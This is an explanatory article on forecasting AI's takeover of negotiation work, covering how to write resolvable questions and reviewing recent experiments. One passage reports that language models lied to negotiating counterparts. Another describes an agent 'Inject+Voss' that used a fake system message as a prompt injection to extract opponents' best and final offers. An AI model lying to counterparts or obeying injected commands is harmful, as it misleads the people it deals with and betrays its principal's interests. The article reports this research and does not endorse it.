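# Forecasting when AI will take over a professional task, and judging claims that it never will

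## What has to be defined before a date can be given

Forecasts about AI and professional work estimate when, if ever, AI systems will do a task that people now do for a living, such as reading an X-ray or drafting a contract. Executives, economists, AI researchers and members of the professions all make them. A usable forecast names an event, a date and a probability. Many public statements lack at least one of these, and some are confident denials, which claim with near certainty that AI will never do the task. Forecasters usually start with a definition of the task and measurements of what current systems can do. They then extrapolate from past progress, consult experts and allow for how slowly organisations change.

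Negotiation is a convenient case to work through in full because people often call it irreducibly human and researchers have studied it in quantitative experiments.

Two 2025 predictions about AI in negotiation seem to contradict each other. Icertis, which sells contract-management software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives at companies with over 5,000 employees in the United States, Britain and India. According to its *+80% of C-Suite Leaders are Ready for AI Agents to Negotiate* (2025), 53% believed that AI agents would negotiate customer or supplier deals for their business within a year, and another 34% expected this in one to three years. The total, 87%, appears to be the basis for a report by the legal news service Law360 that nearly nine in ten business leaders expect AI agents to be leading contract negotiations by 2028. Five months before the survey came out, the University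 of Calgary's *Will AI replace human negotiators?* (2025) presented the view of Leighton Wilks, who teaches negotiation at a Canadian business school. He accepts that AI helps people practise and prepare, but he expects it to assist human negotiators, not replace them.

Both could be right. The executives gave a view about their own companies: would software conduct deals there? One renewed packaging contract would be enough for a yes. The published wording sets no standard of quality and no minimum number of deals, and it leaves open whether a person signs off at the end. Wilks was talking about an occupation, and about whether people will still be needed in it. A company in 2028 could have agents settling thousands of small supply orders and a full staff of human negotiators working on the large ones, and neither statement would be false. (The survey also comes from a firm with a product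 to sell, and 56% of the same executives were very concerned about giving agents autonomy without proper guardrails. Expecting something is different from having decided to allow it.)

### Models, agents, tasks and jobs

A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large amount of text and produces text in response to instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take many steps towards a goal. A negotiating agent might search a supplier's file, send an offer, process the reply and send another offer.

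A task is one piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as negotiating a supply price. An occupation is a set of tasks done by one person. A purchasing manager negotiates prices but also picks suppliers, chases late deliveries and trains junior staff, so software that negotiates prices well takes over only one of the manager's tasks. The difference matters because experts give much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

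An AI system has a capability if it can do the task to a stated standard under stated conditions, whether or not anybody uses it. Adoption means that organisations have AI do the task in place of people. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on this subject and found that most studies assess only whether a machine could technically do the work. The usual measures of how "exposed" an occupation is to AI leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. A high exposure score for negotiators would therefore be little help in predicting when companies will stop hiring them.

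### What a probability with a date means

Someone who gives a 60% chance that an event happens by the end of 2030 is also giving a 40% chance that it happens later or never. The 60% is cumulative, so their figure for the end of 2035 cannot be lower than 60%. A useful related measure is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A steady hazard rate of 20% gives a cumulative chance of 20% after one year, 36% after two and about 49% after three (one minus 0.8 cubed).

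One outcome cannot show that a 60% forecast was wrong, because an event with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares each result to a single draw from a distribution, so telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one requires outcomes on many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

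None of this arithmetic can begin until somebody has settled whether the event happened, and for most statements about AI and negotiation nobody could.

### Writing a question that can be settled

*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, shows what goes wrong when a question is vague, using the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these happen months apart. "AI will negotiate" has more possible meanings, and they may come true years apart.

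It helps to split the work of a negotiation into parts first. Someone has to learn what the client wants, which the client often cannot say in full until a trade-off comes up. They then prepare by researching past prices, other suppliers, and the other side's likely alternatives. The two sides exchange information and make offers, then agree on the exact terms and commit to them. Afterwards, someone has to maintain the relationship, because next year's negotiation depends on it.

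Present products and experiments cover different parts of this list. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes agents from the firm Regrello that help with preparation by drafting terms, flagging risks and simulating the effect of a tariff, then leave the final negotiation to people. The best-documented academic test, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), covers almost the opposite parts. It had language models and business students exchange information, make offers and close deals in exercises adapted from MBA courses. But each side received private instructions that fixed what every possible term was worth to it, so no one had to find out what a client wanted, and the two sides didn't need to get along afterwards.

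The omitted parts are probably among the harder ones. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rate a task by the knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. They call it complex if it is demanding on at least three of the four. Haggling over a price with a scoring sheet has a clear goal and needs little context, while finding out what a client would give up for faster delivery has a less clear goal and needs more context. More than 70% of the experiments in their review tested simple, well-defined tasks, so there is reason to check which part of a job an impressive result covers.

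Changing any of the conditions below can move a date by years, and public statements about AI and negotiation seldom specify more than one or two of them.

| What to fix | A setting that brings the date closer | A setting that pushes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparator | Students who have finished a course | The best negotiator a company could hire |
| Medium | Typed messages | A day in a room with several people |
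| Stakes | Points, or a small prize | A client's money or a lawsuit |
| Disclosure | The other side doesn't know it faces an AI | The other side knows and can prepare for it |
| Reliability | A good average | No ruinous deal in a thousand |
| Cost | Any | Less than a professional's fee |

Zhu and colleagues defend using students as a comparator by citing a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, which found that trained students perform comparably to professional negotiators. If that holds generally, the first row of the table matters less than it seems to. But this is only one study, and the students in *PieArena* all came from a single elite school, so a careful forecaster would still name the comparator in the question.

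A forecasting question needs numerical thresholds for reliability and cost, but extreme thresholds make it a poor question. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to questions about technology, gives the example of asking when 100% of jobs will be automatable. The answer could be very different for 99.999%, because a few unusual jobs may remain unautomatable for uninteresting reasons. Asking when AI will win every negotiation has the same fault, since no human negotiator does that either.

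A forecast also needs a deadline and a way to judge whether it came true. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on public questions, requires an explicit date in the text and advises question writers to define terms, cover edge cases and name a fall-back in case the chosen source stops publishing. The guidelines also recommend what they call Phil Tetlock's clairvoyance test, after the psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked at the future could say definitively whether the criteria had been met. One of the guidelines' examples of a failure is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, since nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one they did supply. A question about whether AI will "truly" negotiate fails in the same way. A separate Metaculus checklist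 for moderators adds that a question's headline should claim neither more nor less than its criteria.

Even careful authors get this wrong fairly often. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, cancelling them without an answer. Bosse and colleagues built an automatic question writer and had an expert check 100 of its questions. Three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named source did not publish the figures. Loose wording has also spoiled bets between people who presumably thought they understood each other. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from cell cultures for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to decide.

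### Measuring a negotiation

Judging whether an AI "matches a human negotiator" requires a scale, and negotiation has a reasonably good one. It starts from each party's walk-away value, what that party gets without a deal. Textbooks call the option that provides this value the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

Suppose the owner of a workshop has a firm offer of 400,000 for it. A second buyer would pay up to 500,000, because above that price another building would be a better purchase. The owner and the second buyer agree on 440,000, which leaves the owner 40,000 better off than without the deal and the buyer 60,000 better off. The total pie is the gain the deal creates above both walk-away values, in this case 100,000. The seller's pie share is 40%.

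Zhu and colleagues generalize this. If an agreement is worth *u* to a party and walking away is worth *b*, that party's surplus is *s = u − b*. The total pie is the sum of the surpluses, *P = s₁ + s₂*, and each party's pie share is its surplus divided by *P*. Any price between 400,000 and 500,000 leaves both parties better off, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit were 390,000, there would be no such zone, and the right result would be no deal. *PieArena* uses a no-deal exercise of this kind to screen out models that do not reliably walk away.

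The price alone is very weak evidence of how well anyone negotiated. If the seller's other offer had been 420,000, the same price of 440,000 would have meant a pie of 80,000 and a seller's share of only 25%. An experimenter who sets both walk-away values in a classroom can compute the share exactly, but real business negotiations are much harder to score because each side hides its own value.

When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiating several issues changes this. For example, the workshop's price could stay at 440,000 while the parties also settle when the seller moves out and whether the machines stay. Six extra months in the building are worth 30,000 to the seller and cost the buyer 5,000. The machines are worth 25,000 to the buyer, and the seller could get 10,000 for them elsewhere.

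| Terms, at a price of 440,000 | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller leaves now and takes the machines | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Seller stays six months and takes the machines | 70,000 | 55,000 | 125,000 |
| Seller leaves now and the machines stay | 30,000 | 85,000 | 115,000 |
| Seller stays six months and the machines stay | 60,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 |

Either concession alone leaves one party worse off than in the first row, but the two together leave each party 20,000 better off. Meeting halfway on both issues (three months, half the machines) looks fair but would produce a pie of about 120,000, which is 20,000 less than the trade would produce. To find the trade, the parties have to learn that they rank the two issues differently, and each has some reason to hide its ranking.

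A negotiator therefore needs two scores. One is the size of the pie as a percentage of the largest possible, which is 71% in the first row and 100% in the last. The other is the negotiator's share of the pie. The share alone can mislead, because a seller who won half of the smaller pie would get 50,000, while a seller with 43% of the larger one gets 60,000.

### Three levels, written as questions

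Most disputes about AI and negotiation mix up three events. At the *test level*, AI matches trained negotiators in short text exercises with scored outcomes. At the *professional level*, it matches the median working professional in live negotiations with real stakes, against people who know that it is an AI. At the *delegation level*, organisations let AI conclude most negotiations of a given kind without a person approving each one. The first two levels are about capability, and the third is about adoption. Here is each as a question that a judge could settle. The thresholds and dates are illustrative, and a forecaster with a different purpose would pick others.

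> *Will AI match trained negotiators in short text exercises by 31 December 2027?*
>
> This question resolves yes if a study published by that date reports at least 200 typed negotiations between one AI system and people who have completed a university negotiation course or negotiate for a living. The study must include one exercise over price alone and one over several issues. Walk-away values must be private, roles must be assigned at random, and nobody may steer the AI. On each exercise, the AI's average gain above its walk-away value must be at least 95% of the average gain of trained people playing the same roles against other trained people. A failure to agree counts as a gain of zero. If qualifying studies conflict, the result of the one with the most negotiations is used. If there is no qualifying study, the question resolves no.

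The *PieArena* exercises, with up to six rounds of typed messages and students at the end of their course, are close to this description. The 95% threshold is there because "match" is vague. In one multi-issue exercise, the students took 53.8% of the pie and the AI took 46.2%, and Zhu and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. That analysis included only 40 negotiations and could easily have missed a modest real gap, so it doesn't show that the AI and the students were equal. Scoring the gain above the walk-away value combines the size of the pie and the share of it in one number.

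> *Will AI match the median professional negotiator in live commercial negotiations by 31 December 2030?*
>
> The question resolves yes if AI meets the standard below in a trial whose results are public by that date. The trial must randomly assign at least 200 real negotiations to one AI system and at least ten to each of 20 or more professionals with five years' paid experience. Each negotiation must be worth at least $50,000 to a real client. The talks take place by voice, video or in person, and the other side is told beforehand when it will face an AI. No person corrects the AI between the client's briefing and the signed agreement. An independent valuer sets a benchmark for each case in advance and scores all the terms the client obtains against it. If the talks fail, the valuer scores what the client got instead. The AI's average score must at least equal the median professional's,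 at no higher cost to the client, and its deals must not end in dispute or cancellation within a year more often than the professionals' deals. If nobody completes such a trial, the judge annuls the question.

The valuer's estimates stand in for the walk-away values, which nobody will reveal. They are rougher than a scoring sheet, but random assignment keeps their errors from favouring either side. The follow-up year is a crude way to account for the relationship.

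The annulment clause deals with a fault that Parallel Forecast calls a trivial pathway. Its example is a question about when a program would play Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were working on the yearly competition, so the date depended on whether anyone with money and skill would bother, and hardly at all on how difficult the game is. A large negotiation trial is expensive, and a "no" would not be evidence about AI if it only meant that nobody had paid for one. With the clause, though, the probability holds only if a trial takes place, and it may come out too high because companies will be more willing to fund a trial when they expect the AI to do well.

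> *Will large companies let AI conclude most of their routine supplier renewals in 2030?*
>
> The question resolves yes if, in calendar year 2030, AI systems concluded more than half of renegotiated supplier contracts worth between $10,000 and $1 million a year at companies with over 5,000 employees in the United States, Britain and India, without anyone at the buying company approving the individual agreement. People may set price limits and other rules in advance. Renewals on unchanged terms do not count as renegotiated. The source is a survey of contract records, not executives' impressions, at 300 or more such companies drawn at random. It must be conducted by a statistical office or research institute that sells no contracting software, and published by 31 December 2031. If no such survey exists, three judges named before the question opens decide by majority from company disclosures.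 If no two judges agree, they annul the question.

The clause about unchanged terms is meant to prevent what Parallel Forecast calls a spurious resolution, one that fits the question's wording but not its intent. Without the clause, the question could be settled by the kind of automatic renewal system that companies had long before language models.

The clause about individual approval also affects which systems count. Revilla and Saenz sort companies' use of AI into assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous stages, with real firms as examples of each. Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, AI bargains with suppliers over several rounds, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Only Walmart's arrangement would count. In technology purchasing, BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech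 Procurement* found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. Whether the delegation level has been reached therefore depends heavily on which kind of negotiation the question names.

AI need not reach the levels in order. A company might reasonably hand thousands of small renewals to a system that bargains worse than the company's median buyer, if the system is cheap and its buyers have no time for them. It might also refuse to delegate a merger to a system that had beaten every professional in a trial, because someone has to be accountable for the result.

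### How a loose question lets both sides win

A forecast of whether AI will negotiate contracts by 2028 needs to define what counts as negotiating a contract. On the evidence in Revilla and Saenz, AI was already doing so in July 2025, in Walmart's system. Someone who had bet against it could reasonably object that reordering packaging is not what anybody means by negotiating a contract. Revilla and Saenz also cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI-powered tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. The word "help" is broad enough to include a program that summarises the old contract.

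The 2025 executive survey shows how much a claim can change just by being retold. The original wording was that agents would negotiate deals on behalf of the business. Icertis' *The State of Contracting 2026* reports what is apparently the same result as 53% of executives expecting agents to "autonomously negotiate" deals within the next 12 months. A companion announcement, Icertis' *2026 State of Contracting Report Highlights Key Trends Shaping the Year Ahead*, says that more than half expect agents to "support" contract negotiations. On that wording the executives agree with Wilks, the negotiation teacher, who said AI would play a supporting role, while "autonomously negotiate" comes close to the delegation level. A year from the survey's publication ended in September 2026, but the 53% forecast can't be scored because the published question never defined what would count. Icertis lists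 the leading uses of AI in contracting as redlining (marking changes in a draft), review and summarising, and people could disagree about whether exchanging redlined drafts is negotiation.

Definitions also tend to shift once a machine succeeds, so that its success no longer counts. Historians of AI use the term "AI effect" for people's habit of treating a skill as a mark of intelligence until a program has it, then reclassifying it as mere computation. The stock example is chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people attributed the result to brute-force search and concluded that chess had never required much intelligence. The definition of negotiation can be narrowed in the same way. Wilks says that negotiations ultimately "require you to sit across the table from another person". Read as a definition, that rules out any text-based system in advance,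 however good its deals are, along with two lawyers who settle a case by email. Enthusiasts stretch the word to cover more, as the redlining example shows.

Some redefinition is honest, because a test can turn out to have measured the wrong thing. Anyone who objects that scoring sheets remove the hardest part of the job, for example, has found a real gap in the *PieArena* design. A forecaster should respond to such an objection by scoring the old question as written, then opening a new one that includes the missing part and has its own date and probability. If an objection appears only after a machine has passed, the forecaster can ask whether a competent person who did the work in the same way, over the same medium and with the same information, would count as having negotiated. If so, the AI system has negotiated too, and whatever the critic still finds missing belongs in the next question.

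## Where AI stands in negotiation now

Programs have negotiated in ordinary language since at least 2017, when Lewis and colleagues trained one on a typed bargaining game, "Deal or No Deal". Each party in the game had its own hidden scoring of several issues (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, 2026). The program improved by playing against itself. In 2022 a team at Meta entered a system, Cicero, in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. The team's paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, reports that Cicero scored more than double the human players' average over 40 games.

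Each of these systems could play only one game. Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which get an exercise as written instructions, much as a student does. Their results are therefore more likely to hold for other negotiations, although the experiments all leave out something a working negotiator has to deal with.

### GPT-5 against business students

In the last class of an MBA negotiation course, Zhu and colleagues had students sell a property to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, with price as the only issue. Across the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the pie and the students 39.7%. On a pie of $100,000, that is a gap of about $20,000, too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

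Half of the sessions used GPT-5 on its own. In the other half, it ran inside extra software, called a harness, that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set a goal and tactics for each round. GPT-5 beat the students in both setups, and the harness made no statistically significant difference to its share, so it apparently needed no special preparation to negotiate well.

However, the design is flawed because the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the buyer has the easier role in this exercise, some of GPT-5's lead comes from the role. Nobody can say how much, because there were no sessions in which students bargained with each other over the same property. Also, seven of the 89 completed sessions ended with no deal. A pie share is undefined without a deal, so the averages presumably leave out any value lost in those sessions.

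The job negotiation, which had several issues, avoided the first problem because the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students took 53.8% of the pie in this exercise, a lead that may have been chance. They had just had a lesson in trading concessions across issues, the skill the exercise called for. They also did it at home as their final assignment, with more time to think than they had in class. The two results are therefore not good evidence that GPT-5 haggles well and is mediocre at finding trades.

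Zhu and colleagues more directly measured the ability to find trades in a similar job exercise by recording how much of the largest possible combined value each pair created. Students negotiated in 23 pairs, and each AI model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Share of the largest possible pie | Same model with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 87.4% | |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
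| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Two copies of Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the harness, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) did significantly better than the students, and a substantial number, including Claude Opus 4.5, did significantly worse. With the harness, no model did significantly worse. A forecaster judging what AI can do now should therefore check what software surrounded the model in a test. A poor score for a bare model may be weak evidence of what a company could build with it in a few weeks.

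These percentages probably overstate AI's ability a little. Two copies of one model phrase and interpret proposals in the same way, which should make it easier for them to find a trade than it would be with a human partner. The table also leaves out models that failed screening. The researchers started with 326 models and kept those that could complete two exercises, one of which was this same job negotiation. They ended up with 13, including some newer models they added along the way.

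### Lies, slips and scoring sheets

Some of what a negotiator wins in such exercises may come from lying. Zhu and colleagues used language models, checked against human raters, to judge transcripts of negotiations between AI systems. The judges put the lie rate at about 11% for Grok-4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents won a slightly larger share of the value, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Grok-4 still got competitive results, so lying was not essential.

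Lie rates were often much higher when price was the only issue. o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model, had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations over several issues and 46.8% in the price negotiation. The researchers attribute this to price hagglers having little to argue with except costs, urgency and rival quotes, none of which the other side can check. In a one-off exercise, such a lie has no consequences for the liar. In a real negotiation, the other side may find out, and the liar can then lose the business or end up in court. A pie share from a price exercise therefore overstates the worth of any negotiator who bluffs heavily, human or AI.

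Averages can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Most of the models almost never accepted terms worse than walking away, but ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so about 5% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 2% of the time. A company that had ERNIE-4.5 settle 10,000 small orders a year might sign 500 contracts that it should have refused. Some faults have gone away quickly. GPT-4.1 calculated correctly in only 5.4% of cases, while its successor GPT-5 did so in 99.6%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated less accurately in multi-issue negotiations with the harness (56.8%) than without it (80.0%), perhaps because the harness gave it more to keep track of.

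All of these scores depend on a payoff sheet that somebody wrote, and problems with that sheet can be hard to see from the results. Since 2010, researchers have entered programs in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where each party's preferences follow a simple formula. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe a later finding by de Jonge about MiCRO, a strategy that doesn't learn or try to work out what its opponent wants. It outperformed the strongest entries from four editions of the contest by exploiting regularities in the formulas, so the winners' success evidently didn't come from negotiating skill alone. MBA exercises are richer than those formulas, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real negotiations often involve more than two parties and preferences that nobody has specified.

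### What AI agents do to each other

In a much larger experiment, AI negotiated on both sides. An MIT-led team invited people to write instructions for an AI agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease between landlord and tenant, and the terms of a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an early report by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), covers 253 participants from more than 50 countries and about 120,000 negotiations. The final paper, in the journal PNAS, covers more than 180,000, according to the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

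The main finding was that warm agents did well. A language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it stressed warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. In the negotiations over several issues, warmer agents earned more points for themselves and created more value in total. They also left a better impression on the other agent.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached a deal more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the negotiations that ended in agreement, warmer agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more. Invented figures can illustrate the pattern. Suppose a gentle agent closes 90% of its negotiations for 50 points each, a tough one closes 60% for 60 points each, and failing to agree earns nothing. The gentle agent averages 45 points and the tough one 36, although the tough one gets better terms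 whenever it reaches a deal. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little. "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, did well on nearly every measure.

The competition could not have shown that AI has become a good negotiator. In the early report, every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in its instructions. The ranking therefore compared the instructions, and some agent would have come first even if GPT-4o-mini were a bad negotiator.

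A tactic that beats another AI may also be useless against a person. One of the stronger entries, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, which means hiding commands to an AI in text that it will read. The agent sent its opponents what looked like a system message, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assuring them that the answer would stay private. Many people would be suspicious of such a request, but language models complied. The overall winner, "NegoMate", was instructed to write out its reasoning before each of nearly 400 negotiations, including the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Human negotiators learn to prepare this way but often don't. Vaccaro says in the GlobeNewswire release that AI and human opponents call for different tactics.

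The team has also tested the agents on people. By the time of the early report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with them, and the researchers were still collecting data because they wanted at least 100 negotiations per agent. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt correlated moderately with the ratings that AI agents gave (0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Warmth may therefore make a good impression on people too, but this result doesn't show whether it gets better terms from them.

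### The same total from different behaviour

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI on the same bargaining problem. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents each to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each of the other colours. Players took turns proposing trades, with three proposals each, and anyone who valued red chips highly could gain by buying them from someone who didn't. The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid them what they gained in one of their two games. They then gave the same starting positions to two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a purpose-built program. The program continually estimated what the chips were worth to each opponent and proposed the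 trade with the best expected gain.

In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The purpose-built program did best, achieving 74% to 80% depending on the version.

GPT-4o matched people's totals in the experiment, but it bargained differently. It made cautious offers that gave the other side a good deal, and other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of them. People proposed trades that looked fairer and were turned down more often. No group contained both people and AI, so GPT-4o's partners were always as generous as it was. Against a hard bargainer, it could have lost a lot. The equal totals therefore don't show that GPT-4o would do as well as people when negotiating against them, which is what the professional level concerns.

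Purpose-built programs also did well in a simulated freight market tournament that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran in 2026. Shippers and carriers haggled over prices, and a matching procedure then decided who worked with whom. The researchers, some of whom work for Freight Technologies, entered nine purpose-built programs and later added nine language models. Against the two strongest programs, the language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

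This study had no human participants and is weak evidence about the best AI. Its language models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) and ran on a single workstation. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, found a business partner only 2.5% of the time because it took longer than the 90 seconds allowed for an answer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, made the highest raw profit of the twelve participants on the shippers' side, though not by a significant margin.

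The tournament is a reminder that some bargaining doesn't need a language model. If price is the only issue and the range of sensible prices is known, a formula can do the job with little computing power. The tournament also shows that a ranking can depend heavily on market conditions. One program, which had learned by trial and error in one-to-one negotiations, beat all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for their business, it found a partner in only 16% of negotiations, down from 62%.

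### Real belongings and real owners

In all of these exercises, the agent had precisely defined goals. A person who hires a negotiator has to explain their goals, and often does it badly. Two experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included this step.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco agreed to let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each person's agent then had a budget of $100 and posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

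The market that counted was one of four. In two of them every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about the difference until the end.

The stronger model got better terms. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

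People barely noticed the difference. On average, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that AI negotiates well, because a person who sees only one price can't tell whether a better negotiator would have got a better one.

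The instructions employees gave their agents made much less difference than the model did. Some employees asked for a friendly style and others for hard bargaining. Items from sellers who asked for hard bargaining went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for that. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less either.

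The project had no comparison market in which employees haggled for themselves, so the 186 deals show that AI agents can run a small market, from interviewing owners to agreeing on deals, but not that the agents got better prices than their owners would have. The conditions were also easy, since the traders were colleagues, the goods were cheap, and no agent faced a business whose income depended on the other side's mistakes. Beating Haiku is not a very high standard for Opus 4.5 either, because without a harness Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than students at creating joint value in *PieArena*. Claude also missed things in the interviews. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which suggests that Claude had understood his taste but not what he needed.

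A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well an agent understands its client. Employees brought in a book to give away, told Claude for about five minutes what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, says 201 people in six offices took part. Each of them also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the one the agent had worked out from the conversation. The two rankings put any given pair of books in the same order 61% of the time.

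Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short talk, though it is not far above the 50% an agent would get by tossing a coin. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. That fits the suspicion that exercises with payoff sheets leave out one of the harder parts of the work, which is learning what the client wants. It doesn't show that AI is worse at this than people are, because no human agent had the same five-minute conversation.

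The researchers also reran the trading many times with different models and instructions. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the rest also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Realtid reports that ruthlessness gained an agent 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus gained about six times as much. So the model again mattered more than the instructions. But *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a report on the French technology site Clubic, points out that these scores used Claude's ranking of the books, not the owner's. An agent could score well by getting a book that its owner didn't particularly want.

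The results of the book exchange and the MIT competition may not conflict much, though they seem to differ on whether ruthlessness helps an agent. In the MIT competition, ruthless agents did worse because others refused to deal with them, and toughness helped only when the agents reached a deal. A refusal probably does less harm to an agent on a trading floor, because it can find another partner.

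### AI against people who persuade for a living

Two other studies compared AI with paid professionals, with real money at stake. Both are more about persuasion than negotiation, and their results conflict.

The less favourable study comes from debt collection in China. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025) compared AI and human callers who phoned people about overdue loans. The study included a randomised experiment, so differences between the borrowers don't explain the result. After a month, the AI callers had recovered up to 9 percentage points less than the human callers. Handing the borrowers over to human callers after the first days closed much of the gap, but not all. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid slightly less than those called by people from the start. The economists suggest that a promise to a machine may feel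 less binding than a promise to a person.

The AI callers date from about 2021, before the current kind of language model was in general use, so the study is much weaker evidence about how well a caller built today would talk. But the possible effect of a promise may depend on what borrowers think of machines rather than on how fluent the machine is, so a better model would not necessarily remove it. A question about the professional level should also include the follow-up year, because a test that ended with the phone call would have missed the lasting deficit.

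The study more favourable to AI, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), tested recent AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, who ask members of the public for money or support. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is strong evidence against the idea that people with practised social skills have a safe lead over AI whenever the aim is to change what someone else does.

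It is harder to say how much of this persuasiveness carries over to negotiation. A canvasser wants one thing from a person who mostly has no reason to resist except the cost. A negotiator has to decide what to concede as well as what to say, and faces someone who wants something back and has a walk-away value to protect. Persuasiveness helps with what to say but not with choosing which of the client's wishes to give up, so an AI that persuades well could still accept a poor trade. The five years between the AI systems are an obvious explanation for the two studies' different results, but debtors and donors are also in very different positions, since a donor can enjoy giving and hardly anyone enjoys paying a debt collector.

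### The evidence on the three levels

The table sets out how close each experiment came to the conditions of real negotiation.

| Experiment | Who faced the AI | Human standard for comparison | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Business students; other AI | Trained students | Course credit, feedback, a lottery |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Other AI, and people in an unfinished part | None in the main competition | Prizes for the designers |
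| Qian and colleagues | Other AI | People recruited online | A few dollars |
| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | Other programs | None | Nothing |
| Anthropic's office market | Other AI | None | Used goods, median price $12 |
| Anthropic's book exchange | Other AI | None | A book |
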